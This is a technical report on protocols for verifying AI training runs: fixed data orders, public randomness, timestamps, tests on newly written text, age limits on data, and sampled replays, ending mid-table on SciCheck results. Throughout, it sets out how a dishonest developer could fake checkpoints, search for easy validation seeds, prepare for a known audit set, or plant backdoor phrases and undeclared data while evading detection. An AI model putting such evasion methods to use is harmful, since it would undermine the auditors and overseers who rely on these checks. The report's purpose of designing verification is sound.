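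The verifier can test whether a checkpoint fits the data order without retraining anything. It first estimates the median jump in memorisation score at checkpoint 417 for passages from anywhere in the training data. If the checkpoint is unrelated to the passages that the seed assigns to segment 417, each of those passages has an even chance of exceeding the median. If 70 out of 100 exceed it, the order is very probably right, because chance would produce 70 or more only about once in 25,000 tries. The verifier can also test only a few passages per checkpoint and pool the counts. The test does not detect the order of passages within a segment, so the prover has to save at least two checkpoints in every pass through the data.

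Open-1B's seed does not depend on its data, so some changes to the documents would not affect the data order. Donaghy and colleagues use one generator to choose which source (web pages, code, mathematics and so on) supplies the next document, another to order the files within each source, and another to order the documents within each file. The order is the same on one chip as on a large cluster, so anyone can reconstruct it. But the generators depend on the run's seed of 42, the names of the sources and the positions of the files, and not on what the documents contain, so replacing a document with another of the same length would leave everything else in place. Open-1B relies on exact replay to expose such a change.

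Choi and colleagues conclude that the declared dataset is the only one anybody could efficiently find that would lead to the reported checkpoints if the prover trained on it truthfully. That condition matters because a prover who plans to lie from the outset can commit to a harmless dataset, use the correct seed, and still train on undeclared batches. The starting weights and the order of the declared data would both be correct. The seed prevents a prover from finding a different explanation for a finished run, but only other checks can show that the prover followed the declared plan.

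The scheme also requires the data to exist before training, which excludes reinforcement learning and other methods that generate data along the way.

### The random-oracle assumption

The argument that a changed dataset gives an unrelated order depends on treating the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary device that returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever an input is repeated. With such a device, guessing and checking would be the fastest way to find two datasets with similar orders. For long lists of passages, that would take impossibly many guesses.

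A real hash function is a short public program whose code completely determines its output. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can build a true random oracle, and leave the search for a more suitable cryptographic tool to later work. Cryptographers have constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Those schemes are highly artificial, however, and designers of practical systems routinely assume that a real hash function behaves like a random oracle. It is reasonable to assume this here too, but there is then good reason to expect the seed to be secure without a proof that it is.

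Choi and colleagues also assume that nobody can make examples that push the weights in a chosen direction regardless of the current weights. No known method produces such examples, but they would work even if the forger could not predict the order of the data.

### Searching for a favourable seed

Even a perfect random oracle would not stop the prover from guessing and checking, which takes little compute for some purposes. The prover's 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and each gives a different validation subset. If the prover will report its loss on that subset, it has a reason to look for an easy one before training begins.

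The prover first needs a rough estimate of how hard each passage is, which it can get from another language model. With a model a hundredth of the size, evaluating every passage once takes about one three-hundredth of the computation of the main run. To judge a seed, the prover then only looks up 10,000 estimates and averages them. A standard shuffling algorithm fills the last positions first, so the prover can stop as soon as it has the validation subset. At a billion look-ups a second, trying every seed would take about 12 hours.

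Choi and colleagues do not calculate how much the prover could gain from this, but it can be estimated. The average difficulty of a random subset approximately follows a normal distribution, so the easiest of N subsets is expected to lie less than √(2 ln N) standard errors below the mean. For 4.3 billion subsets, this upper limit is 6.7, and a more exact calculation gives 6.3. In the earlier example, 10,000 passages gave a standard error of 0.005 nats, so the expected gain would be about 0.03 nats.

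| Seeds tried | Expected advantage in standard errors | Expected advantage in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.016 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 0.024 |
| 4.3 billion | 6.3 | 0.032 |

In the same example, a prover who did only half the claimed computation ended up with a loss 0.033 nats too high. Choosing the easiest of 4.3 billion subsets would hide nearly all of that excess. The advantage from this choice is smaller if different passages are difficult for the two models, and it falls to 0.028 nats if their losses have a correlation of 0.9.

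Allowing the prover a shorter number would help only a little, because 1,000 tries give half the advantage that 4.3 billion do. A prover who runs out of values can also easily get around the 32-bit limit by changing one comma in one passage and starting again with a new set of seeds.

The same search is much less useful for choosing starting weights. In a model with 1.61 billion weights, even the best of 4.3 billion random starts would point almost at right angles to any target the prover chose, with a cosine of about 0.00016, where 1 would be exactly the right direction. An easy validation subset would also have little effect on the memorisation test, because that test uses changes in loss. The prover could, however, gain some control over the order of the data. There are a billion ways to assign three passages to 1,000 segments, so it could probably find a seed that put three chosen passages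 in the segments it wanted.

Public randomness removes the choice. The parties replace the prover's number with a value that nobody could have known when the prover committed to its data, such as a lottery draw or the hash of the next block on a public blockchain. The seed becomes

s = H(R ∘ v)

where R is the published hash of the data and settings and v is the public value. The prover then gets one validation subset at random and can't search for a better one.

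The verifier still has to watch for repeated attempts. A prover could register 100 slightly different datasets before the draw, then continue with the one that got the easiest subset and abandon the rest. This would gain the prover about 2.5 standard errors, so the verifier needs a public list of every registration. Nguyen and colleagues' ledger would provide one, because it keeps every plan a scientist posts and the verdict on it.

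Even if the validation subset is drawn fairly, the prover has to know which passages to hold out, so it could secretly train on them. The loss on that subset is useful for monitoring a run, but it cannot replace the fresh test batches of step 5.

### Audits on data the prover had already seen

Some cryptographic schemes for certifying models get this last step wrong. They are for owners who want to keep a model secret, such as an insurer that uses one to decide claims. The owner commits to the model and then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the model is true without revealing anything else about it. Typically, the statement is that the committed model correctly answers at least 95% of the questions in an audit set.

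In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) tested what an owner could do if it saw the audit set before committing. They chose training data so that ordinary training would produce a model that did well on the audit set and badly elsewhere. One model got over 99% of the audit set right but less than 30% of fresh examples from the same distribution. Others seemed to treat men and women equally on the audit set, but treated them almost as unequally as possible on other data.

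A proof of correct training would not have helped, because the owner carried out the training procedure correctly and was dishonest only in choosing the data. Standard statistical tests regularly failed to distinguish the training data from the audit data. The method also worked when the owner knew only a small part of the audit set. Most of these experiments used decision trees, which classify an example by a series of simple comparisons, and the evidence for neural networks is still preliminary. But a large network can memorise far more than a small tree, and there is no obvious reason why it would be harder to prepare for a known test.

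The zero-knowledge proofs in these schemes are valid. The trouble is that each proof concerns one model h and one audit set S. If f is the pass-or-fail test, the proof establishes that

f(h, S) = 1

The auditor wants to know whether h would also do well on new data from the same distribution. As with a measured loss, the result on S carries over to new data only if the auditor drew S at random after the owner had fixed h. If the owner built h to do well on S, stronger cryptography can't make the inference valid, and a larger audit set won't help much as long as the model can memorise the answers.

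Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of these did not clearly specify when the owner would see the audit data, and their designers had suggested using public datasets, which the owner could study beforehand. The three schemes were one for decision trees by Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues, one for image classifiers called zkCNN, and a more general one called ezDPS.

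The other three rely on data from the owner. Confidential-PROFITT certifies that a decision tree is fair, but assumes that the owner commits honestly to the training data. In P2NIA, the owner generates the audit data from part of its own training data. Confidential-DPproof certifies that training added enough random noise to protect the people in the dataset. The calculation assumes that each person's record appears once, so if the owner includes a record several times, the certificate overstates that person's protection.

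Three schemes withstood the attack. The one by Kang and colleagues already used the right order. The owner commits to its model, both sides pay a deposit, and the client then reveals the test questions. An owner that fails the test or refuses to take it loses its deposit. The other two, FairProof and OATH, check the model's fairness on real users' queries.

Luck and colleagues' repair follows the same order as Kang and colleagues' scheme and adds a statistical guarantee. The owner commits to the model, the auditor draws n random examples, and the owner proves how the model performs on them. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most t, it passes any model whose error rate on the sample is at most t + δ, for some margin δ. Hoeffding's inequality limits both the probability of failing a model that meets the target and the probability of passing one whose true error rate is above t + 2δ.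 With 40,000 examples and a margin of one percentage point, both probabilities are below 0.001. For a target of 5%, the auditor would pass models with an error rate of up to 6% on the sample and could be confident that their true error rate was no higher than 7%. With 10,000 examples, the same confidence requires a margin of two percentage points, which raises the limit on the true error rate to 9%.

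zkCNN, ezDPS and the decision-tree scheme could use this order without changes to their proofs. This order does not help Confidential-DPproof, because its certificate depends on training data that only the owner can supply. Luck and colleagues suggest that individuals might sign their own records, which would expose duplicates, but they have not worked out an efficient version.

The repair also uses up audit data. An owner normally sees the questions during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones next time. The alternatives are to hide the questions with more elaborate cryptography or to run continuous checks on users' queries.

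### Timestamps

The order of steps can be enforced only if everyone agrees when each commitment appeared. To establish this, the prover can send the commitment's hash to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the date, or post the hash on a public ledger.

Fang and colleagues emphasise timestamps for disputes over who owns a model. Without them, a thief who obtained the owner's whole training record could submit an exact copy, and a court could not tell which came first. Timestamps also help if the thief has only the final weights and constructs a different record that ends with them, since the owner can show that it had those weights earlier. This works only if the owner registered the model before the theft.

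A timestamp gives the latest date a file could have been created. A checkpoint timestamped 3 March existed by then, but it may be years older. Public randomness gives the earliest date the declared run could have started. If the seed depends on a lottery draw on 1 February, nobody could have known the prescribed starting weights or data order before that day. If the 1,000-segment run took four weeks, the verifier would expect a new checkpoint hash about every 40 minutes.

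These dates make it hard for a prover to substitute a different record after training. They are less effective against a prover that secretly trained the model before the declared run began. It could invent checkpoints in advance and publish their hashes at suitable intervals, and every timestamp would be genuine. It would still have to connect the new random starting weights to the weights from the secret run, so the record would contain a false join or invented checkpoints. The verifier would have to find these by examining the checkpoints themselves.

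A commitment proves that a file existed by a certain date, not that it came from honest training. Fang and colleagues recommend commitments partly because nobody can yet prove that checks on the training steps will defeat every forger. But a commitment only prevents the prover from changing its account of the training, so the checks are still needed to test whether that account is true.

A commitment also doesn't show what happened before it. Nguyen and colleagues verify only that a run followed the posted plan, and scientists can explore freely before posting it. A scientist could try 50 settings on the same test questions, post a plan for the best one and carry it out perfectly. The record of that run would be accurate, but the reported score would still be too good, as with any test set used repeatedly.

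## Rules about recent data

Two rules about dates can strengthen this protocol. A fresh-test rule protects the reported loss by having the verifier measure the final loss on text that people wrote after the prover committed to its final weights, so the model can't have trained on it. Under an age limit, the prover may train only on text from before a set date. This protects the declared data, because the prover can't have written that text to suit weights it already had.

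### Testing on text newer than the model

In the 1,000-segment example, the prover commits to checkpoint 1,000 and claims a loss of 2.60 on English web pages. The verifier waits two weeks, draws pages at random from those that appeared in the meantime, and measures the loss on them. The verifier doesn't have to keep the pages secret beforehand, because they don't exist when the prover commits. It also doesn't have to trust the prover's account of which passages it held out.

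Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, describe a benchmark that works on this principle. For the July 2026 round they collected 500 new samples in each of 14 categories, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code, and tested 80 models. Each model splits text into tokens in its own way, so losses per token are not comparable. Tan and colleagues therefore compare compression rates:

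CR = 100 · B / (8n)

Here n is the length of the text in bytes, and B is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions, which is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens. If a token averages four bytes, a loss of 2.60 nats per token is a rate of about 11.7%. Google's Gemma-4-31B had the lowest average across the categories, at 6.00%.

### How the date of a text affects the loss

A higher loss on new text does not show that the prover lied, because honest models also predict text less well the further it lies from their training period. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured this by training a separate model with 411 million weights on each year of three large web collections, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t for the model that trained on year s, the excess loss is

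ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) corrects for some years' text being easier to predict than others'. The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training text and the test text. It grew faster when the test text came from after the training year than from before it.

The raw loss can still fall, because web text in all three collections has become more compressible over the years. For example, *Nacrith* (2026) describes a compression program built around a small language model from October 2024. The program compressed a British government report from October 2025 to 0.723 bits per byte, but a 19th-century literary text only to 0.918. The report can't have been in the model's training data, but it still compressed better, presumably because modern official prose is more regular.

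Benchmarks that sort their questions by date are just as hard to interpret. *TiEBe* (2025) tests models on notable world events. Accuracy was roughly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' training cut-offs. An honestly trained model should show this drop, since its training data doesn't cover events after its cut-off.

A lower score on recent puzzles is more suspicious, because puzzles require reasoning more than recent knowledge, but it is still ambiguous. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), all nine models scored lower on puzzles posted after their cut-offs than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier, with drops ranging from 6 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for Grok 4.7. The models may have seen the old puzzles in training, or the new ones may be harder. With only 56 new puzzles, each drop has a standard error of about 8 points,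 and only the three largest drops are more than twice that.

The form of the test matters too. *Test of Time* (2025) drew two kinds of question from the same scientific papers. Most models did visibly worse on papers from after their cut-offs when they had to fill in words missing from the original text, but the drop disappeared when a language model had turned the papers into multi-step questions. A verifier who measures loss on original wording is therefore using the kind of test more sensitive to earlier exposure.

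Another approach is to look for signs of memorisation instead of low scores. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) computes a contamination score from how a model's predictions change when it sees other examples from the same dataset. Across six models, the median contamination score on annual benchmarks was 5 to 15 points lower for editions from after the model's cut-off. This drop is expected, but the editions may also differ in other ways.

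### Reference models as a control

The verifier can separate the effect of the date from the effect of cheating by running other models on the same text. It needs an old batch, from the same period and sources as the text behind the prover's claim, and a new batch from after the commitment. If P is the prover's model and R the average of several reference models, it computes

D = [L_P(new) − L_P(old)] − [L_R(new) − L_R(old)]

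Suppose the prover's loss rises from 2.60 on the old batch to 2.67 on the new one, while the reference models' average rises from 2.72 to 2.77. Then D is 0.02 nats, and most of the rise in the prover's loss comes from the change in the text. If the prover had trained on the old batch, its loss might have risen from 2.60 to 2.72, which would make D 0.07.

All the models are scored on the same passages, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The larger uncertainty is how much the rise differs between honest models. If five reference models' rises have a standard deviation of 0.02, a D of 0.02 is unremarkable. A D of 0.07 would occur by chance between one and two per cent of the time, which justifies a closer look but is weak grounds for an accusation.

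The control relies on changes in loss because absolute levels depend too much on each developer's choice of data. In Tan and colleagues' results, Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, compressed news from July 2026 to 7.99% of its original size, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger model from 2026, compressed it to 8.25%. Qwen did better on computer-science papers, compressing them to 6.52%, compared with 7.79% for Llama. Model size alone predicted the rates with a typical error of 0.29 percentage points, which is about 4% of the rate for a mid-sized model, or roughly 0.1 nats on a loss of 2.60.

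The reference models should have training periods similar to the prover's, since models with older data tend to have higher loss on new text. A reference model whose weights were public before the new batch was written can't have trained on it. Exposure to the old batch is harder to rule out. A reference model that trained on the old batch will show too large a rise in loss from that batch to the new one, which makes D smaller and can hide a cheating prover.

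A developer's stated cut-off is not enough, because a model's effective cut-off often differs from it, as *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) notes from earlier research. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates the effective cut-off by measuring a model's loss on versions of the same text from successive months and taking the month with the lowest relative loss. Some models have reliable cut-offs by design. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small English models, each trained on text that stops at a different year between 2011 and 2022. These models could help a verifier estimate how the rise depends on a model's age, but they are too old and small to stand in for a current model.

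### Copies and planted text

A new page can contain old text. News sites reprint agency reports, programmers copy code between projects, and a preprint from March may have circulated privately since December. Tan and colleagues remove near-duplicates from their test set, but acknowledge that the models may have seen copies elsewhere. For example, if 2% of the new passages are copies of old text, and the model's loss on them is 1 nat lower than on fresh text, the measured loss is 0.02 nats too low. A verifier who has the declared training data can search it for copies of the test passages, but this won't find copies in undeclared data. Reference models will have seen some of the same old text, so comparing the model with them removes part of the error.

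The prover may also influence the source. It could train on unpublished articles and put them online after committing to its weights. It could also gain an advantage unintentionally if it runs a popular AI assistant and people publish what the assistant writes. A new model from the same developer would probably predict the assistant's text unusually well, and reference models from other developers would not share that advantage. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text over two of their web collections and found that the estimated share of such text was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose sharply.

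The parties should choose sources that the prover can't easily write for, such as court judgments and parliamentary debates, and limit how much text comes from any one website. They should agree on the sources before training starts and pick the pages at random afterwards. The claim must then cover that kind of text too.

### An age limit on training data

A prover can support its declared data by showing where each passage appears in a large public dataset. But anyone who publishes web pages can get text into such a dataset, so a prover could plant a message there and later cite it as independent. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that these datasets be old enough to make any violation that relies on them impractically slow.

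One fake they describe uses training code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data, instead of calculating updates. A model with 1.61 billion weights takes up 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, about 0.2% of the text in the 1,000-segment run if passages have 4,096 tokens, so the volume of data would not reveal the fake. Inspecting the code should expose it. Even without that inspection, the age limit blocks it, because text from before the secret training can't contain the resulting weights. The limit blocks data made to fit existing checkpoints for the same reason.

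With a two-year limit, a prover who finishes a secret model today would have to plant its text now and wait two years to use it, and by then the model would be out of date. But some planted text doesn't depend on any weights. A phrase meant to create a backdoor works on models that don't exist yet, so a prover could plant it years ahead.

The verifier also needs evidence of a passage's age from a source other than the prover, since anyone can write an old date on a new page. Independent archives can provide it. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages started in 2007, releases its collections monthly, and a timestamped hash of each collection would show that nobody altered it later. Data from AI models are harder to date because developers often generate them for a particular run. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover hand over the program that generated such data, but acknowledge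 that someone could design that program maliciously too.

They say only that an age limit would come at a cost in performance. Thomas and colleagues' experiments give some idea of the size, although none of them tested such a limit directly:

- When they trained existing models further on biomedical abstracts or scientific preprints, text that was five years old gave worse results than text from the current year in every comparison.
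- When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to classify software vulnerabilities, examples from the latest year gave 2.63 percentage points higher accuracy on the following year's cases than examples from all earlier years.
- When they trained models from scratch, leaving out web text more than five years old usually improved predictions for the next year's web pages and biomedical texts, but gave no clear advantage on preprints.

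A two-year limit would presumably reduce the model's usefulness less than a five-year one. The model would still have no information about the latest two years' events unless it could retrieve it from another source.

If public randomness fixes the data order after the prover commits to its data, the prover can't fit the data to weights it doesn't yet know, even without an age limit. The limit then mostly guards against planted text, and two years of data is a lot to give up for that. A milder rule could allow a small share of recent text and have the verifier examine the segments that contain it more closely.

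### A dated example

Suppose the 1,000-segment run takes place in February 2027 under both rules, with a two-year age limit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | Latest archive date for training text |
| 25 January 2027 | The prover commits to its data and settings |
| 1 February 2027 | A lottery draw fixes the seed and training starts |
| 1 March 2027 | The prover commits to the final weights |
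| 2–15 March 2027 | People write the pages that the test will draw on |
| 16 March 2027 | A second lottery draw selects the test passages |

| What the prover does | Fresh-test rule | Age limit |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly trains on its own validation passages in February 2027 | Exposes the false loss | No effect |
| Finishes a secret model in November 2026 and writes data in December that appear to lead to it | No effect | Blocks it |
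| Finishes a secret model in November 2024 and plants such data in December 2024 | No effect | Allows it, but the model is over two years old |
| Adds undeclared text from 2023 | No effect | No effect |
| Adds undeclared text from 2026 | No effect | Forbids it, and a large amount may be detectable |

The last row is unusual because the verifier can look for undeclared data without knowing what they are. A model trained only on text from before February 2025 should have no information about the events of 2026. The verifier can test it with questions about those events, or estimate its effective cut-off from its loss on text from successive months. An effective cut-off earlier than the declared one may have an innocent cause, such as many old pages in the collection, but one that is clearly later is hard to explain without undeclared data. The method won't catch a few undeclared passages, or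 recent text that mentions no recent facts.

### Showing when a computation happened

The fresh-test rule needs a reliable date only for the final commitment. To rule out a history that the prover made up in advance or afterwards, the verifier needs dates for the intermediate steps. Baker and colleagues list several ways to get them.

The lottery draw already gives the earliest date for the start of the declared run. The verifier could date the later segments too by releasing a new random value before each one, which the prover would use to shuffle the passages within that segment. If a replay later confirms segment 417, the prover can't have computed it before the 417th value came out. Rival states may not trust each other to choose such values. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a design for monitoring data centres, uses coin-flip protocols for this purpose. In a simple version,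 each side publishes the hash of a secret random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can steer the result, although one could refuse to reveal its number.

A published checkpoint hash sets the latest date a training segment could have finished. If the prover publishes the hash within 40 minutes of receiving the random value, a confirmed segment must have taken place in those 40 minutes, so the prover can't spend a month constructing a convincing fake. This does not show what else the prover's chips were doing during that time.

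Schemes differ in how often they require commitments. In Su and colleagues' design, the provider posts the hashes of its checkpoints only after training ends, so the hashes don't show that it produced the checkpoints one at a time. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the prover commits to the weights, the data and the optimiser's state at every step, using short fingerprints because a full record would be far too long. If the prover sends these out as training proceeds, each step has its own date.

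Monitoring equipment can supply dates without relying on the prover's announcements. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design, proposes devices that record the traffic between a data centre's machines. The verifier receives only signed hashes of the records but can later demand that a random sample of the records be examined in a secure facility. According to the draft, such records can link each pass of data through a model to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran.

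Verifiable delay functions can show that a minimum amount of time passed between two events. They take many steps to compute, and extra machines don't help because every step needs the result of the one before. Checking the answer is quick. A common construction squares a number T times:

y = x^(2^T) mod N

"Mod N" means that only the remainder after division by N is kept. With x = 3 and N = 77, three squarings give 9, 4 and 16. In practice N has hundreds of digits, and nobody may know its prime factors, since they would allow a shortcut. After receiving y, the verifier picks a random prime ℓ and divides 2^T by it, which gives a quotient q and a remainder r. The prover sends π = x^q mod N, and the verifier checks that

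π^ℓ · x^r = y mod N

This takes the verifier a few hundred multiplications, even if T is in the billions.

A prover could run a chain of such functions alongside its training, starting each one from the previous output combined with the hash of the latest checkpoint. If each takes 40 minutes, a chain of 1,000 shows that the first checkpoint's hash existed about four weeks before the chain ended. Someone who fabricated the whole record afterwards would need another four weeks to build the chain, but this is a weak deterrent because the chain needs only one processor and the forger can wait. The time estimate also assumes that nobody has a chip that squares numbers much faster than the verifier believes possible. Baker and colleagues say only that delay functions could "perhaps" contribute. Where both sides trust a public ledger, ordinary timestamps serve the same purpose and also give a calendar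 date.

Showing that a machine was idle would help to rule out a secret run before the declared one, but none of these methods does this. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note from December 2025, outlines a test for it. The verifier sends a short random value, and the prover uses it to fill 99% of the machine's memory through a slow series of hashes. The verifier then keeps sending new values, and each correct answer requires the contents of the whole memory. If the prover had cleared a substantial part of the memory for other work, it would have to recompute that part and would answer too late. The note warns that it probably contains major errors. It also leaves open whether a prover could cheat by moving the contents to a disk or the calculation to another processor.

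### Datasets that arrive in sequence

Some developers continue to train a model as new data arrive, so they can't commit to all the data at the start. Choi and colleagues extend their method to this case by having the prover compute a new seed from each new dataset, use it to fix the order of that dataset, and continue training from the current weights. Each dataset must be large enough that the prover can't search for a convenient order. Three passages have only six possible orders, but twenty have 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take 77 years to try at a billion a second.

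Realistic datasets easily meet this condition. *TiC-LM* (2025) trained models on 114 monthly Common Crawl collections, one at a time. The collections contain 2.9 trillion tokens in total, or about six million passages of 4,096 tokens per month. The models forgot much of the older text unless they trained on some of it again. A prover would therefore have to declare the old passages in each month's mix, and the verifier should expect weaker memorisation jumps for those repeats.

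Another weakness remains whatever the size of the second dataset. When that dataset arrives, the prover already knows the starting weights, because training on the first dataset produced them. It could write or select passages to suit those weights. A random order offers little protection if the dataset is too small to move the weights far, since training on each passage then starts from weights close to the known ones. Choi and colleagues' condition addresses only the search for an order.

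A short minimum age for training data would help. Suppose a public draw on 1 June fixes the order of the June training. Nobody could know the exact weights at the end of June before that draw, so text from an archive that closed in May can't have been written to fit them. The prover could use the May archive for its July training. A lag of one or two months excludes much less recent data than a lag of two years, though it gives less protection against text planted for other purposes.

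### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. It attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts at update 5,000 depend on the weights after update 4,999, so the prover can't hash the attempts before training or put them in a random order. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to such training, or to methods that train several models together.

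The prover can still commit to the procedure that generates the data. It can fix the tasks and their order, the scoring program, the number of attempts at each task and the rule for choosing which attempts to train on. It also has to fix the random values that the model uses to choose its words. Otherwise it could keep generating attempts until it got one that suited it. An attempt with a 1% chance has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries. Baker and colleagues mention changing the sampling seed so that a model's outputs depend on a value from the verifier, which would stop the prover from choosing the random values itself.

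Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3 for the next word. The procedure assigns the range from 0 to 0.7 to "yes" and the range from 0.7 to 1 to "no". If the seed gives 0.82 for this position, the next word must be "no". The verifier can check a finished attempt by running the model over the text in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position. This is much faster than generating the attempt again. Rounding differences between chips will occasionally change a word, so the verifier has to allow a small number of mismatches.

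If the model searches the web or a person scores its answers, the verifier can't reproduce the search results or the scores and has to rely on a committed log. The memorisation test would also need recalibrating. The model wrote the attempts itself, so it already assigns them high probability, and training makes the low-scoring ones less probable instead of more. Choi and colleagues did not try the test on this kind of data.

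The fresh-test rule still applies, but loss on web text is the wrong measure because reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at tasks. For a similar reason, Tan and colleagues restrict their benchmark to models without this later training. A verifier would need new tasks, such as mathematics problems written after the final commitment, and enough of them for a precise estimate.

This limit affects a growing part of AI development. Choi and colleagues believed when they published their protocol in 2023 that it would suit most training of large models. By July 2025, xAI was describing the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the scale of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Later that year, DeepSeek reported that the later stages of training for its V3.2 model took more than 10% as much computation as pretraining. Most developers do not publish the proportion.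 If reinforcement learning takes half of a run's computation, a seed that fixes the order of the data covers only the other half.

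## Re-running sampled parts of the training

The memorisation test and the fixed data order both concern the passages a prover declares. If the prover also trained on other text, the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Re-running part of the training can reveal undeclared text, because the weights at the end of a segment depend on everything the prover trained on during it. The verifier starts from the segment's first checkpoint and trains on the declared batches alone. If the prover also used an undeclared batch, the result will differ from the reported checkpoint.

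Choi and colleagues compared the memorisation test with replay by adding undeclared data to the 1st, 10th or last of the 18 segments of a GPT-2 run. They added either 50% more text from the same source as the declared data or 5% more from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The memorisation test, run on 1% of the declared passages, showed nothing unusual, since the model had trained on all of them. Replay detected both additions, because the re-run weights were further from the reported ones than honest re-runs were from each other.

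### What a replay compares

In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the verifier loads checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, runs the declared updates on the declared batches, and computes its own version of the next checkpoint, Ŵᵢ. It accepts the segment if the distance between Ŵᵢ and the reported Wᵢ is within a tolerance. The parties have to set the tolerance beforehand, because it depends on the chips, the model, the data and the number of updates between checkpoints. Jia and colleagues suggest using the average size of a few individual updates. That seems loose, since it would let a prover falsify roughly one update in every segment.

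A fixed tolerance also works badly when the weights hardly move, as at the end of most runs. A prover could skip such a segment entirely and still be within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues therefore divide the error by the average distance that the two versions moved:

e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ · (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

The double bars stand for the length of the difference between two sets of weights. If both versions moved 10 units from the starting checkpoint and ended 0.2 units apart, e is 0.02. If the prover did no training and reported the starting weights again, e is 2, the largest possible value.

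Honest replays also give an e above zero unless the training code is fully reproducible. Choi and colleagues call a segment reproducible if e stays below a limit ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the randomness comes from the hardware.

The verifier needs chips that can run the segment, and may be unable to get them if the prover uses rare or proprietary hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest a workaround but have not tested it. The verifier asks the prover to re-run the segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, then applies the tests that take little compute to the new checkpoints. It can repeat this until the remaining pieces are small enough for the verifier to re-run.

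### How many segments to replay

Suppose that a share s of the segments is false and that a replay always exposes a false segment.

1. A segment drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − s.
2. If the verifier draws k segments independently, all of them are honest with probability (1 − s)^k.
3. The verifier therefore catches the prover with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

In practice the verifier would not draw the same segment twice, which makes the true probability slightly higher. The formula assumes that the prover committed to its checkpoints before the draw.

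If the prover falsified 5% of the run's 1,000 segments, replaying 60 random segments would have about a 95% chance of detecting it, since 0.95^60 is 0.046. The replays take 6% of the run's computation, which for Open-1B would be about a week on one machine with eight H100 chips. But if the only false segment is the join between two genuine runs, 60 replays have only a 6% chance of finding it. The table gives exact values for draws without repeats.

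| False segments out of 1,000 | Caught by 10 replays | Caught by 60 replays | Replays needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 100 | 65% | 99.9% | 29 |
| 50 | 40% | 96% | 57 |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 258 |
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 950 |

When at least 5% of the segments are false, the number of replays needed hardly depends on the length of the run. A run of 10,000 segments with 5% false would still need only about 59 replays, or 0.6% of its computation. Random replay therefore detects widespread falsification in large runs efficiently, but it is poor at catching a prover who needs to falsify only one segment.

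The probability of detection also falls if replay sometimes misses a false segment. If replay exposes only half of the false segments it tests, 60 replays have a 78% chance of catching someone who falsified 5% of the segments.

### Using cheap tests to choose segments

A false join usually stands out in the distances between consecutive checkpoints, which the verifier can calculate for the whole run without any training. The verifier could reserve 20 of its 60 replays for the most suspicious segments, which would almost certainly include an ordinary false join. The other 40, drawn at random, would still have an 88% chance of catching a prover who falsified 5% of the run. Compared with drawing all 60 at random, this slightly lowers the chance of catching such a prover but makes finding a single large fake much more likely.

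In each pass through the data, Jia and colleagues' verifier re-runs only the stretches in which the weights moved furthest. Honest training tends to change the weights in small steps, and they expect a forger's errors to be easier to see in large ones. In Choi and colleagues' experiment with undeclared data, the weights moved noticeably further than usual during the altered segment, so this rule would have selected that segment. A segment is also worth replaying if its λ, the estimate of how much declared data the prover may have skipped, is high.

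Some replays should still be random because a prover can run all these tests itself before handing over the record. Choi and colleagues point out that a prover could replace some of a segment's declared text with an equal amount of undeclared text. The segment would then contain the usual amount of training, and the weights would move about as far as normal. The omission would raise λ, but if little text were left out, the rise could be smaller than the sampling error.

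As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, a prover who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would probably escape both kinds of replay, and that much data may be enough to plant a backdoor.

### A trial on 2,700 small runs

Nguyen and colleagues tested the detection formula in November 2026 with their SciCheck scheme. They trained 2,700 models with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights each. The models were of three types: a simple network that classified particle-physics data, a convolutional network that told cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits.

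In the dishonest runs, the trainer reversed the sign of some gradients, corrupted some of the training data, or stopped early and invented the rest. To invent the missing part, the trainer copied the statistics from the last genuine pass through the data, added a little noise, and resubmitted the last real checkpoint for every skipped step. Each kind of cheating affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the gradients, the data or the run.

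SciCheck combines statistical detectors with replays of ten random segments of 50 updates each. Nguyen and colleagues report its accuracy as an F1 score, which is 1 if the verifier rejects every dishonest run and no honest ones. A verifier that rejected every run would have scored 0.40 in this trial.

| Type of model | F1 score | Honest runs rejected | Dishonest runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.966 | 0% | 4.4% |
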